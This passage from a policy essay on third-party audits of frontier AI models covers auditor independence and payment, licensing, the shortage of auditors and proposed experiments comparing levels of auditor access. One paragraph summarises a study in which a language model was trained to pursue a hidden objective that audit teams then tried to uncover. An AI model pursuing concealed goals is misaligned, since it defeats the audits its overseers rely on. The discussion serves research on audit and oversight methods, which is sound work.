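The best evidence comes from outside AI, in a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

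The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment alone mattered. Checking a chimney is easier than checking a judgement about catastrophic risk, but vaguer judgements should, if anything, make it easier for auditors to please a client.

Illinois could adopt a similar system fairly easily. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. If that is too much for the state, appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years that the developer can't cut short would remove much of the commercial pressure on them. Brundage and colleagues would require outside payment only at AAL-3 and above, which seems too high a threshold because commercial pressure also affects simpler audits.

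Auditors' independence also depends on ties other than payment. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined fees from AI companies for its evaluations, but SE Gyges's objections to METR are mostly about its social ties and lack of power. Accenture has a different conflict of interest. It also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it may benefit if leading models seem safe.

### Licensing and the shortage of auditors

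Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors and let a regulator revoke the licences of dishonest ones. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of leading models. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress wouldn't require evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

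The main difficulty in licensing auditors by exam is knowing what to test. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports open questions about the science of evaluation and evaluators' independence. An exam written now might test methods that stop working within a year. It could also favour large accounting firms, which are used to licensing, over small groups that know more about models. It might be better to start by licensing organisations provisionally and having the regulator repeat a sample of their work.

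There are also few people to license. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. Many people who understand how to train a leading model work for the companies under audit. A long waiting period before they could audit a former employer would protect independence but make the shortage worse. Audit firms could hire specialists as subcontractors, so that a financial auditor could check the records while a machine-learning researcher tests the model.

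Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If Accenture spent $1 billion entirely on staff costing $400,000 a year each, it could employ 500 people for those five years, though computing will presumably take a good part of the money. Both companies have an interest in presenting this as progress, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

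Auditors need good methods as well as access and enough staff, because even six people with a company's entire archive can ask the wrong questions. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face may have a stake in this, since it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but her point is sound.

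### Comparing audits of the same system

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a small test of whether access matters. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one with only black-box access failed. Because there was only one black-box team, its failure might have been due to bad luck or a lack of skill. The test also can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

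The test with planted faults, proposed earlier for comparing kinds of training, could be adapted to compare the benefits of access to a model's internals and access to the company's documents and data. Every team would get two weeks of black-box access to the same system and then hand in a sealed report. For the next two weeks, a third of the teams would also get the internals, a third would also get the documents and data, and a third would continue with black-box access alone. The last group is necessary because any team finds more faults with extra time.

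If the number of new faults had a standard deviation of two, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two faults between groups would require this many teams in each:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 2² ≈ 16**

That makes 48 teams, which would be hard to recruit from such a small field, though graduate students could fill some of the places. If documents helped as much as access to the model's internals, developers could satisfy many auditors without exposing their weights. If neither helped much, auditors would do better to spend their money on harder tests.

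The Gujarat design would be a good way to study the dispute over payment. There are too few large AI developers for a useful experiment, but New York City could assign and pay auditors for a random half of the employers that need bias audits, then have analysts recalculate the results from the original records. A regulator could find out whether licences help by including licensed and unlicensed auditors in the test with planted faults.

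Real audits could provide evidence sooner. Before METR's team reads a company's private records, it could write down its conclusion from public information and black-box tests, and later publish it alongside its final conclusion. A few dozen such pairs would show how often deeper access changed an evaluator's conclusion, at least for companies willing to grant it.
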